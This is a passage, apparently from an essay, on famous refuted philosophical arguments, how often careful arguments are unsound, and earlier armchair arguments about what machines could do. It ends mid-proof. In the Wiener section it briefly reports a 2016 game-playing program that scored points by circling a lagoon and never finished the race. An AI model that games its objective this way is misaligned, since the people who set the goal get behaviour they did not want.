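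Cohen also tries to improve the argument by granting incompatibilism. If free choices are valuable because the chooser could have done otherwise, then a free choice between writing a poem and planting a tree is valuable too. God could have created people who face only innocent choices like this one. If choices between right and wrong are worth twice as much, he could have made up the difference by creating twice as many people. A theist can reply that no number of innocent choices is worth as much as one serious moral choice, but she would have to defend that claim.

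Philosophers still dispute the free will defence. James Sterba attacked it in 2019, and *Defending the Free Will Defense*, by a philosopher who does not believe in God, defends it against him. Mackie did not prove a contradiction in 1955, but someone still might. Most philosophers still favour atheism despite the failure of his argument, and much of the debate has moved to whether evil makes God's existence unlikely.

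### Knowledge as justified true belief

When philosophers want an example of a successful refutation, they often choose Edmund Gettier's. According to Verhaegh, it grew out of debates in the 1940s and 1950s. In one paper from that period, Norman Malcolm imagined friends deciding whether to walk in a gorge that might be dry. If you say there will be water but have no reason to think so, and there is water, you were right but didn't know. If you have a reason, such as recent rain, and there is water, people will say that you knew. If you have an equally good reason and the gorge is dry, you didn't know. Cases like these suggest an argument:

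1. A person whose belief is false does not know, however good her reasons are.
2. A person who is right but has no good reason does not know either.
3. A person whose belief is true, and who has a good reason for it, does know.
4. So knowledge is justified true belief.

Malcolm himself thought that knowledge also requires confidence. Ayer published a full definition similar to step 4 in 1956, and Roderick Chisholm published another in 1957.

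Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples to step 3. One is the man with ten coins in his pocket. In the other, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know that it is true.

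Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false and that justification carries over to whatever she correctly deduces from that belief. Anyone who rejects either assumption can keep the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, accepts that Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief but denies that it was traditional. The usual story is that philosophers had accepted the definition since Plato, but the only earlier philosophers whom people usually cite for it are Plato, Kant and Russell. Dutant hypothesizes that until about 1950 nearly all Western philosophers thought that knowledge requires a mark that no false belief can have and that an attentive person can detect. Gettier's stories don't threaten that view, because their protagonist, Smith, can detect nothing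 that rules out error, and so the view already implies that he lacks knowledge.

Verhaegh's evidence supports the same conclusion. Nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge, published between 1899 and 1959, rarely tried to define knowledge. In 1949 A. D. Woozley described the traditional view as holding that knowledge and belief differ in kind. Dutant also shows that Chisholm changed his account of the history, first presenting his definition as a suggestion, then calling it "common" in 1966 and "traditional" by 1977.

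McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, instead recalls that the definition of knowledge as justified true belief was the accepted theory before Gettier. That may be true of the decade before 1963, since Gilbert Ryale already noted a "vogue" for such definitions in 1952. But if one counts from a 1947 lecture in which Ayer proposed a very similar definition, the view had been current for 16 years when Gettier refuted it. This weakens Ballantyne's suggestion that the refutation was a substantial achievement because the view went back to Plato.

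Philosophers are far from unanimous about Gettier's refutation, even though it is the best-known candidate for an argument that nearly all of them accept. In 2020, 23.6% of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned toward justified true belief. Another 32.2% preferred a different analysis, and 30.6% thought that knowledge has no analysis. Some of the 23.6% may use "justified" in a strict sense that Smith's belief does not meet, and others may be unconvinced by the refutation. McGinn still defends the definition, and Turri, in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, thinks that Gettier's cases point to a flaw in it but don't obviously refute it.

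### How the errors came to light

In all six cases the error was in a premise rather than the logic. Further reasoning exposed five of the errors. Only Kant's critics needed an observation, and his error lasted longest, perhaps because reasoning alone could not have exposed it. One case is too few to be confident of that explanation.

Writing an argument in formal symbols makes a contradiction easier to find, but someone still has to look for it. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system within nine years because he was working on the same problem. Gödel's axioms for the existence of God were just as explicit, but 46 years passed before anyone showed, using a computer, that they were inconsistent.

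An argument may also survive for a long time only because people overlook the criticism of it. Critics took three years to find the flaw in von Neumann's proof, and most physicists did not notice it for another 31. The times in the table run from an argument's publication to the criticism that changed opinion. These arguments are famous because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often careful arguments fail.

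| Type of failure | Argument | What exposed it | Time the error survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Frege's Basic Law V | Russell's collection of all collections that are not members of themselves | 9 years (1893–1902) |
| Counterexample | Knowledge is justified true belief | Gettier's stories about lucky true beliefs | 16 years (1947–1963) |
| Hidden assumption | Mackie: God and evil are incompatible | Plantinga's story about free people whom God cannot make good | 19 years (1955–1974) |
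| Self-application | The verification criterion | The criterion fails its own test | About 20 years (1930–1950) |
| Hidden assumption | Von Neumann: no hidden variables | Hermann and Bell questioned whether averages must always add up | 34 years (1932–1966) |
| Empirical discovery | Kant: space must be Euclidean | Einstein's theory and the eclipse of 1919 | 138 years (1781–1919) |

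## How large a share of careful arguments is unsound

Nobody seems to have sampled arguments from the philosophical literature and counted how many are unsound. Anyone counting would have to decide whether each premise is true, and philosophers disagree about that. An estimate therefore has to rest on indirect evidence and depends heavily on which arguments it covers.

### What researchers have counted

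Mizrahi and Dickinson (2020), in *Argumentation in Philosophical Practice*, searched an archive for pairs of words that signal a type of argument, such as "therefore" near "necessarily" for a deductive argument and "therefore" near "probably" for an inductive one. Lumer (2020), in *Automated Argument Analysis*, puts the archive at 435,703 texts and estimates that the search caught at most 10% of the arguments of each type. When Lumer tried the word pairs on an article by Derek Parfit, he got one hit, in a passage where Parfit was only explaining how a principle applies. Even a perfect search would show only how philosophers argue, not whether their premises are true. It might show that many philosophers claim only to make a conclusion probable. Such arguments can't be sound in the strict sense, so a full count would need another standard for them.

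Language models have made large surveys of the literature easier. Michael Prinzing used one to classify the citations in 38,442 philosophy articles, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy*. Fewer than 10% of articles cited an empirical source in the early 1970s, and more than half did by the 2020s. However, judging whether an argument's premises are true is much harder than classifying citations.

The closest thing to a count of bad arguments is a collection of 951 critiques of short argumentative texts, on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) scored each critique from 0 to 1 for how well it succeeds. The average was a little over 0.3. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and the team selected some because the best models disagreed about them, so the average is not a failure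 rate for philosophy.

The collection is more useful as evidence that people can agree when they judge arguments. In one test, up to six raters scored 52 critiques separately and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They reduced most of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, and only three remained large. In one case they largely agreed about how strong a critique was but held opposite views about its conclusion. A panel could probably judge a sample of published objections this way. But six colleagues may share mistaken intuitions, and a few of the critiques depended only on intuitions.

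### What incompatible conclusions imply

The limit on how many philosophers can be right has a counterpart for arguments. If philosophers argue for k conclusions that exclude one another, all the sound arguments must support the same one. When each conclusion has the same number of arguments,

share that are sound ≤ 1/k

Suppose philosophers have published 30 arguments about free will, ten each for compatibilism, libertarianism and the view that nobody is free. At least 20 of the 30 are unsound, whichever view is right. If the numbers are unequal, the share of arguments that are sound can be no larger than the share supporting the view with the most arguments.

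This calculation gives the minimum share of unsound arguments, because it assumes that all ten arguments for the true view are sound. If only five of them are, 25 of the 30 arguments are unsound, or 83%.

The limit is higher for arguments against a view, because several views can be false at once. Suppose the 30 arguments consist of ten against each of the three views. If exactly one of the three is true, the 20 arguments against the other two can be sound. If some fourth view is true instead, all 30 can be sound. For k views of which exactly one is true, the limit rises from 1/k to (k − 1)/k.

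Arguments for conditional conclusions can avoid it too. Free will may be compatible with determinism if it only requires acting on one's own reasons, and incompatible if it requires being the ultimate source of one's actions. Arguments for both conditionals can be sound, but a reader must also know which of these free will requires before she can conclude whether she could be free in a deterministic world.

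The limit applies only to papers that argue for rival theories. If 45 of 100 papers argue for one of three rival theories, 15 for each, and the other 55 criticise particular claims or work out what claims imply, we can infer only that at least 30 of the 100 are unsound, because at most one of the theories can be true. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual proportions.

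If one valid argument relies on a premise and another valid argument concludes that the premise is false, they can't both be sound. If a literature consisted entirely of such pairs, with no argument in more than one pair, at least half of its arguments would be unsound. This reasoning doesn't apply when a critic says only that a premise lacks support, as van Inwagen does in reply to the argument from evil, because an argument can be sound even if nobody has a good reason to believe one of its premises.

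The result also depends on what counts as one argument. Ten papers that defend the same argument in slightly different words could count as one argument or as ten. Philosophers who disagree with the majority also have more reason to publish, so arguments may be more evenly divided than opinions are. That would lower the maximum share of arguments that could be sound.

### Conceptual arguments that held up

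Some conceptual arguments, unlike the six famous refuted ones, have lasted very well.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing asked what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. He argued that such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, and take in only a limited part of the page at once, so a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape could copy every step. He concluded that these machines can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rule, and proved that none of them can decide, for every formula of standard logic, whether it is provable. Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel had approached the same notion by different routes, and mathematicians proved that all the definitions cover the same calculations. Nobody has since found a calculation by rule that Turing's machines cannot do.

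In a famous argument, Galileo challenged the view of Aristotle's followers that heavier things fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. Galileo concluded that weight makes no difference, and in 1971 an astronaut on the Moon dropped a hammer and a feather, which landed together.

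Galileo's conclusion is true of falling in a vacuum, but his argument may not prove it without help from experiments. An Aristotelian could reply that two stones tied together are a single body, and that one part of a body has no speed of its own that could slow the rest. In air, a heavier ball does fall faster than a lighter one of the same size.

David Lewis's 1976 result concerns sentences of the form "if A, then C". Many philosophers had found it natural to think that the probability of such a sentence is the probability of C given A. For example, a fair die that lands on an even number has a one in three chance of showing a six, so "if the roll is even, it is a six" should have a probability of 1/3. Lewis supposed that such sentences are true or false like any others, and that the rule continues to hold when someone learns something new. If she learns that the roll is a six, the sentence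 gets a probability of 1. If she learns that it is not a six, the sentence gets 0. Averaging over these two possibilities gives

P(if A, then C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

For the die this is 1/6, but the rule requires 1/3. Philosophers accept the proof but disagree about which assumption to give up. Some deny that "if" sentences are true or false, and others restrict the rule.

Lewis and Galileo both argued against something, which fits the finding that the arguments nearly all philosophers accept are mostly negative. In Turing's case, other people's definitions provided an independent check. But three successes and six failures don't give a success rate of one in three, because these cases aren't a random sample. Critics seldom refute obscure papers, so most failures go unrecorded. A tally of philosophy's results could also easily leave out successes such as Turing's analysis, which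 now belongs to computer science, and Galileo's, which now belongs to physics.

A fairer test would be to take every article in a few journals from, say, 1950 and ask today's specialists whether they accept its argument. Nobody seems to have tried this. The results would show which arguments specialists now reject, though the specialists could be wrong.

### What a computer can check

Computers can find some faults in arguments without anyone having to decide which premises are true. In 2013, Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs, discovered a contradiction in Gödel's axioms for the existence of God. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they took a long time to understand the program's proof and confirm it with a second system.

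Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, trace the contradiction to an omission in one definition. In outline:

1. Gödel defined an "essence" of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. He didn't add that the thing must have the essence itself.
2. Nothing can be different from itself. An impossible property trivially implies every other, so being different from itself is an essence of everything.
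3. A thing has "necessary existence" if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. But nothing could be different from itself, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Gödel took necessary existence to be a "positive" property, along with anything a positive property necessarily implies. Since necessary existence is impossible, it implies being different from itself, which must therefore be positive.
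5. It also follows from Gödel's axioms that being different from itself is not positive.

Requiring that a thing have its own essence repairs the argument. Dana Scott had included this requirement in his version simply because it seemed natural, and Gödel had included it in earlier notes. The mathematician Timothy Chow called the fault a minor, fixable bug. Benzmüller replied in a mailing-list message, *Odifreddi* (2022), that as far as he knew nobody had reported it before. Benzmüller and Scott now say that the philosopher Robert Adams had apparently noticed the problem. Adams had pointed out that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

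Chow's remark matters for any count of unsound arguments. Gödel's 1970 argument was unsound because of a missing clause, but it would count the same as an argument nobody could repair. Counting only the arguments that fail even after obvious repairs would be more informative, although people would disagree about which repairs are obvious.

After the contradiction was repaired, a second program confirmed that the axioms are consistent by constructing a model with one possible world and one being in it. The provers still could not derive a step in Gödel's main text, that a God-like being is possible, until Benzmüller and Scott added an assumption from one of his footnotes. It states that any number of positive properties combine into a positive property.

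*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta 2019) lists other discoveries made with theorem provers. Using a simpler prover, Fitelson and Zalta found an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that an earlier paper had left as an exercise for the reader. Oppenheimer and Zalta had reconstructed Anselm's medieval argument for God's existence with three premises, and the prover showed that one of them was enough. An argument with fewer premises has fewer places to go wrong, but the conclusion here then depends entirely on the remaining premise.

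Automatic provers still fail to prove some valid steps. When Benzmüller turned the work on Gödel's argument into 294 theorems, six provers together proved 232 of them within a minute each. The checking tools can also be faulty. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) describes a tool that searches the computer proofs for terms that the logic of the original argument doesn't contain. The tool needed several corrections while the article was being written, and some of them changed its verdicts.

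The main limitation of automated provers is that they can't detect false premises that are consistent with each other. Of the six refuted arguments, only Frege's had contradictory axioms that a prover could have found. A prover would have accepted Kant's deduction that our minds give space its structure without testing his premise about Euclid's geometry. Someone must also translate an argument into symbols before a program can check it, and the translation can remove the ambiguity that made the original argument fail. Logicians have formalised few philosophical arguments, mostly those already close to mathematics, so the errors they found don't give a general error rate.

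### An error count that philosophy could copy

Researchers in machine learning have counted mistakes in published papers, a kind of count that philosophy lacks. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used the language model GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading conferences and a journal. They limited the search to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and text that contradicts a table. The model flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers.

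Most of the mistakes were minor. In 24 to 36% of papers, depending on where the papers appeared, the model flagged a mistake that might affect the results or how readers interpret them. In one paper, the same error about probability invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

The team also measured the checker's own errors. They examined 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Then they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. With both rates one can correct the raw count:

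true mistakes ≈ flagged mistakes × share confirmed / share of planted mistakes found

This gives 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The figure is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and because the hand-checked papers all contained at least one mistake that the model flagged as potentially serious.

Philosophers could do the same with a random sample of articles. A model could list invalid steps, words that change meaning halfway through, misreported opponents and claims that contradict each other. Philosophers could check its findings and plant errors to see how many it misses. Bianchi and colleagues spent under 50 cents a paper, so checking thousands of articles would be affordable. The share of articles with a confirmed invalid step in the main argument would be a minimum for the share whose arguments are unsound. The count would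 exclude false premises unless they concerned something checkable.

Models may judge philosophical objections less well than they judge formulas. One text in the collection by Cooper and colleagues is an attempt to derive a claim about what someone ought to do from plain facts. Its two premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three human raters gave this objection 0 or close to it, because a report of someone's belief is a plain fact whatever the belief is about. Claude Opus 4 gave the same objection 0.9. The raters gave top or nearly top marks to a different objection, that calling all her beliefs true amounts to saying people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

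GPT-5, the best model in that test, came fairly close to the human raters. On one measure, its scores differed from the main rater's by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.14 for a human colleague. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. But closer agreement with human raters would not help where the raters' intuitions are wrong.

### Skene's charge of a base-rate fallacy

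Philosophers usually judge an argument by how plausible its premises are. In *Philosophical Error and the Economics of Belief Formation*, Skene (2015) argues that they misjudge the significance of arguments, and that their typical evaluations commit the base-rate fallacy by weighing evidence without considering the base rate.

Some invented figures show how large the mistake could be. Suppose that 10% of the theses philosophers propose are true, and that someone can construct a persuasive argument for 90% of the true theses and 60% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 theses, 100 are true, and 90 of those have a persuasive argument. The other 900 are false, and 540 of those have one. A thesis with a persuasive argument therefore has a probability of

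90 / (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

A reader who looks only at the premises gets a very different estimate of how likely an argument is to be sound. If a valid argument has three independent premises that each seem 90% likely, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the conclusion must be at least that likely.

The two figures can't both be right for the same thesis. If the conclusion is only 14% likely, the chance that all three premises are true can't be higher than 14%, so on average each premise should get a probability of about 52% at most. The reader's mistake was to trust her impression of the premises without asking how often false theses have premises that seem just as plausible.

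Everything depends on the invented figures, as the table shows. It keeps the assumption that 90% of true theses have a persuasive argument.

| False theses that have a persuasive argument | Probability of the thesis if 10% of theses are true | Probability of the thesis if 50% of theses are true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 60% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |

Mathematics is near the bottom row, because hardly anyone can construct a convincing proof of something false. Disagreement among philosophers is a reason to place philosophy higher. If able people find good arguments for each of several incompatible theories, false theories must often have persuasive arguments.

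Several arguments can also support the same thesis. On the original figures, each independent persuasive argument multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so it would take six to raise a thesis's probability from 10% to above 50%. But six arguments for one theory are seldom independent, because they tend to rely on the same intuitions.

Skene gave a reason to expect a low share of true theses in an earlier letter in *Philosophy and Rational Irrationality*. To publish regularly, philosophers need to say things that are interesting, original and controversial. Skene argues that almost all such claims are false, and that the profession therefore rewards people for believing and publishing falsehoods.

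The incentive is real, but Skene's "almost all" fits some claims much better than others. If ten theories compete, the claim that a particular one is true starts with a low probability, while the claim that it is false starts at 90%. An equally persuasive argument raises the probability of the negative claim to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.06), or about 93%. A negative claim may also be interesting and original, as Lewis's result was.

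The base-rate argument gives both sides reason to take starting probabilities seriously, but it doesn't settle which ones to use. Skene uses the argument to defend common sense, which Skene takes to include the claim that the mind is a separate substance from the body. Someone who trusts common sense will give that claim a high starting probability, so the arguments for physicalism would have to be strong to overturn it. More than half of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured physicalism, however, and many of them would give the claim a different starting probability.

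A philosopher sometimes doesn't need a base rate, because she can see that her premises are true. For example, the falsity of many philosophical theories is no reason to doubt that all vixens are female. But philosophers who argued persuasively for false theses also thought they could see that their premises were true, so a philosopher's confidence supports her argument only if such confidence is more common among people who are right than among people who are wrong.

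Skene ends the article by discussing whether it defeats itself, since it is an original and controversial piece of philosophy with a persuasive argument. A reader who applies its charge consistently should not be fully convinced by it. The arithmetic in the table doesn't depend on the reader's verdict on the article, and the reader still has to choose a row.

### The range the evidence allows

The evidence is consistent with anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the arguments for rival answers to a disputed question being unsound. If arguments about free will were split among the rival positions in the same proportions as respondents to the 2020 survey, at least a third would be unsound. The same assumption gives a minimum of 62% for normative ethics. If ten rival theories of consciousness each had the same number of arguments, at least 90% of those arguments would be unsound. These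 minimums assume that every argument for the true answer is sound, so the real shares are probably higher, and probably above half for most such questions.

The evidence is compatible with a much smaller share of unsound arguments among objections to a precisely stated claim. Lewis's proof and the arguments nearly all philosophers accept are of this kind, but they are the best examples anyone can find. Ordinary objections may be unsound far more often, particularly when an opponent has a valid reply that contradicts one of their premises.

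An estimate for all careful arguments therefore depends mostly on what share of them defend rival theories. In the earlier example, 45 of 100 papers do. If between 67 and 95% of those are unsound, and between 10 and 60% of the rest, then between 36 and 76% of all the papers are unsound. The 10%, the 60% and the 45 papers are guesses. It is reasonable to say that most careful arguments for bold answers to big questions are unsound, but we cannot yet say whether most careful arguments are unsound when modest objections and conditional results are also counted.

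## Earlier armchair arguments about what machines can do

People have argued from the armchair for more than seventy years about what machines could ever do. These arguments are easier to check than arguments about free will, because engineers have since built machines that settle some of the disputes.

Events can settle claims about behaviour, such as the claim that no computer will play good chess, but not claims about understanding or consciousness, because two people may agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands anything. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known critic of early AI research, made a similar distinction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He set aside whether robots could be conscious and asked only how far a digital computer could manage simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games and reading sentences.

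### Turing and Wiener

In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing's case that a machine could do well ran roughly as follows:

1. A digital computer can carry out any procedure that someone can set out as exact rules, as his own 1936 analysis suggested.
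2. Nobody has given a good reason to think that human conversation lies beyond every such procedure.
3. Programmers need not write the whole procedure themselves, because they could build a simple machine and teach it as one teaches a child.
4. So a computer will probably be able to converse like a person.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he spent much of the paper answering objections. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, traces the practice of compiling sceptical arguments about AI back to Turing's paper.

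Turing correctly predicted the behaviour but expected it about 25 years too early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character. The interrogators took the model for the human 73% of the time. Turing also greatly underestimated how much memory the machine would need, but he was right that it would have to learn.

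In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the common reassurance that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. He reasoned that a machine that learns from experience changes its own methods faster than people can follow, so it may reach its goal in ways its makers did not foresee. If the goal they gave it differs from what they want, it will still pursue the goal they gave it. Wiener had some evidence, since Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already learned to beat Samuel.

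Later machines behaved as Wiener expected. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program never finished the race because it scored more by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets. Wiener also warned that people might not understand a machine's methods until long after it had finished its task.

Wiener was a poorer judge of the machines of his own day. Dreyfus points out that Wiener told a meeting in 1959 that chess programs could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. In October 1960 one of the leading programs lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

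### Bar-Hillel on translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation, came to think that its main goal was hopeless. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, rests the case on one sentence from a story about a boy looking for his toy box: "The box was in the pen." The argument is roughly:

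1. Here "pen" must mean a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.
2. Readers see this because they know how big such things are, and the surrounding text does not give a machine that knowledge.
3. A machine could have such knowledge only if someone supplied it with a universal encyclopedia.
4. Nobody could do that, because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.
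5. So no machine can reliably translate as well as a qualified person.

Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might infer the extra facts about the chairs instead of storing them, but said that nobody had seriously proposed how. His conclusion also varied in strength. In places he ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for the foreseeable future, but elsewhere he claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant in the story.

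The cautious version held up for decades, but the strong one is false, because language models now routinely interpret the sentence correctly. Step 3 was the mistake. The models picked up roughly how big boxes and pens are by learning to predict words in enormous quantities of text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia.

Step 2 was partly right. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that one can settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for a reader who already knows a good deal about the world. He did not foresee that a machine could get this knowledge from other texts. Yet in an earlier version of the argument, Bar-Hillel (1959) recommended research into "machines that will learn to translate". He had thought of the method that eventually worked, but did not see that it undermined his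 argument.

His broader claims are harder to judge. He thought a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator as long as such sentences turned up at all. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he also gave up hope of acceptable machine translations of real literature. But people can disagree about what is acceptable, and qualified translators make mistakes too.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

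The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to show that no machine could be a complete model of a human mind. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, is in outline:

1. Any machine that proves theorems by rule corresponds to a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it cannot prove a certain sentence G, which amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system". Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931.
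3. A person can see that G is true, since it correctly describes itself as unprovable.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot.

One could add the Gödel sentence G to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have an unprovable sentence of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas, who later described his argument as a recipe for answering any particular claim that the mind is a machine. He did not mean it to show that minds are better than machines at everything.

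Critics usually attack step 3. With Con for "the system is consistent", Gödel's reasoning establishes only that

Con → G

The machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know the system is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but a system that reproduced all her mathematical reasoning would be extremely complicated. Frege worked for years on a much simpler one without noticing that it was inconsistent. Turing had already replied to an objection of this kind in 1950, saying that nobody had proved human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines.

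The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. *Paradigms for computation* quotes his conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" calculation procedure to find mathematical truths. But they might use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound. To conclude that minds do not compute at all, Penrose also needs the premise that mathematicians could recognise the soundness of whatever procedure they use.

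According to *Paradigms for computation*, many people inferred from Gödel's theorem that human creativity is not computable, and concluded that there were many things computers would never do. In mathematics, AI has shown that expectation to be wrong, most clearly with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

The proof does not refute Lucas or Penrose, because it derives the hypothesis from standard axioms, while their argument concerns a sentence that a given system cannot derive. A machine could prove every theorem that mathematicians have proved and there would still be a sentence it could not prove. The formal argument is therefore no stronger or weaker than it was before 2026, and its critics still have good reason to reject one of its premises.

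### Dreyfus on rules and skill

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus thought the field was heading for failure, and gave a reason that went beyond the poor results so far:

1. A digital computer works only on separate, unambiguous pieces of data, which it handles by explicit rules.
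2. Everyday skills do not work this way. What a word means depends on its context, and the context depends on what the words mean. A program that had to settle every meaning exactly would go round in a circle, but people leave vague whatever they don't need to settle.
3. So a digital computer cannot acquire these skills.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that people use their bodies and needs to pick out what is relevant, and that nobody can reduce these to a fixed list of facts and goals. He concluded that, for reasons of principle, AI can never be completely realised. He allowed that someone might build an intelligent artificial body from parts sufficiently like human ones, but thought the interesting question was whether a digital computer would be enough.

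In 1965 he had divided intelligent activity into four areas, which makes his forecasts easy to check.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers in 1965 | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Suitable | Programs already did this |
| Simple formal tasks | Nim, checkers | Suitable | Computers can play both perfectly |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics that no fixed procedure can decide | Suitable only to a small extent | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading go player in 2016, and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 |
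| Informal tasks | Riddles, translation, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Neural networks do all three |

Dreyfus, not Simon, was right about the following ten years. A computer did not become chess champion until three decades after Simon's deadline. The historian Daniel Crevier, quoted in *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, credits some of Dreyfus's comments with "accuracy and perceptiveness". Dreyfus said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over". The programs he had attacked, which relied on hand-written rules and facts, never acquired everyday common sense.

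His claim about digital computers in general has not held up. Premise 1 treats two levels of description as one. A neural network on a digital computer performs exact arithmetic by explicit rules, but nobody has written rules for what its words mean. What it has learned about them is spread over a vast number of adjustable values, and it can treat a word differently in each new context. In *What Can Computers Do Now?*, Schuering and Schmid (2024) still said only that AI combining different methods was "coming closer to disproving" him. That now looks too cautious for the tasks in his own table.

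Dreyfus came close to the right answer when he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer that works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and whose individual parts do not have simple, easily described functions. This is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus took Shannon to mean a machine that could not be digital, and did not consider that a digital computer might imitate it.

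Dreyfus had said that digital computers could not do these things. A defender can say that language models rely on text written by people with bodies and needs, and get from it an understanding they could not have developed alone. That may be true, but it is a different claim, because it allows that computers can do these things when they have human writing to learn from.

### Neural networks and systematic thought

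In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of model of the mind. Their main argument was roughly:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone able to think that John loves Mary is also able to think that Mary loves John.
2. If thoughts consist of parts that can be rearranged, as sentences consist of words, this is just what one would expect.
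3. Nothing about a neural network as such guarantees it, since someone could build a network that has one of these abilities and lacks the other.
4. So neural networks do not explain thought, unless they are merely a way of building a system of structured symbols.

This claim is about explanation and doesn't imply that networks will fail at any task. But many readers expected them to be bad at combining familiar words in new ways, and for a time they were. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice", along with the command "jump" on its own. The networks correctly followed only about 1% of new commands containing "jump". In 2023 the same researchers reported that a network trained on a long series of small puzzles that required recombining words did about as well as people on a similar test.

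*What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that larger and richer training can fundamentally change how a network generalises, so results from toy problems may mislead. This is strong evidence against the expectation but much weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. They could reply that a network that succeeds has learned to build structured symbols, which their conclusion allows for. They could also reply that extensive training shows how a network can become systematic but doesn't explain why human thought always is. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to assess the first reply, and good test scores alone will not settle either one.

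### A claimed proof that learning cannot succeed

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in various situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, A must satisfy

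P(A's behaviour in s is human-like) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

If a situation allows ten behaviours and two are human-like, chance is 20%, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε that may be small but not negligible. The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method solves this learning problem in a feasible time.
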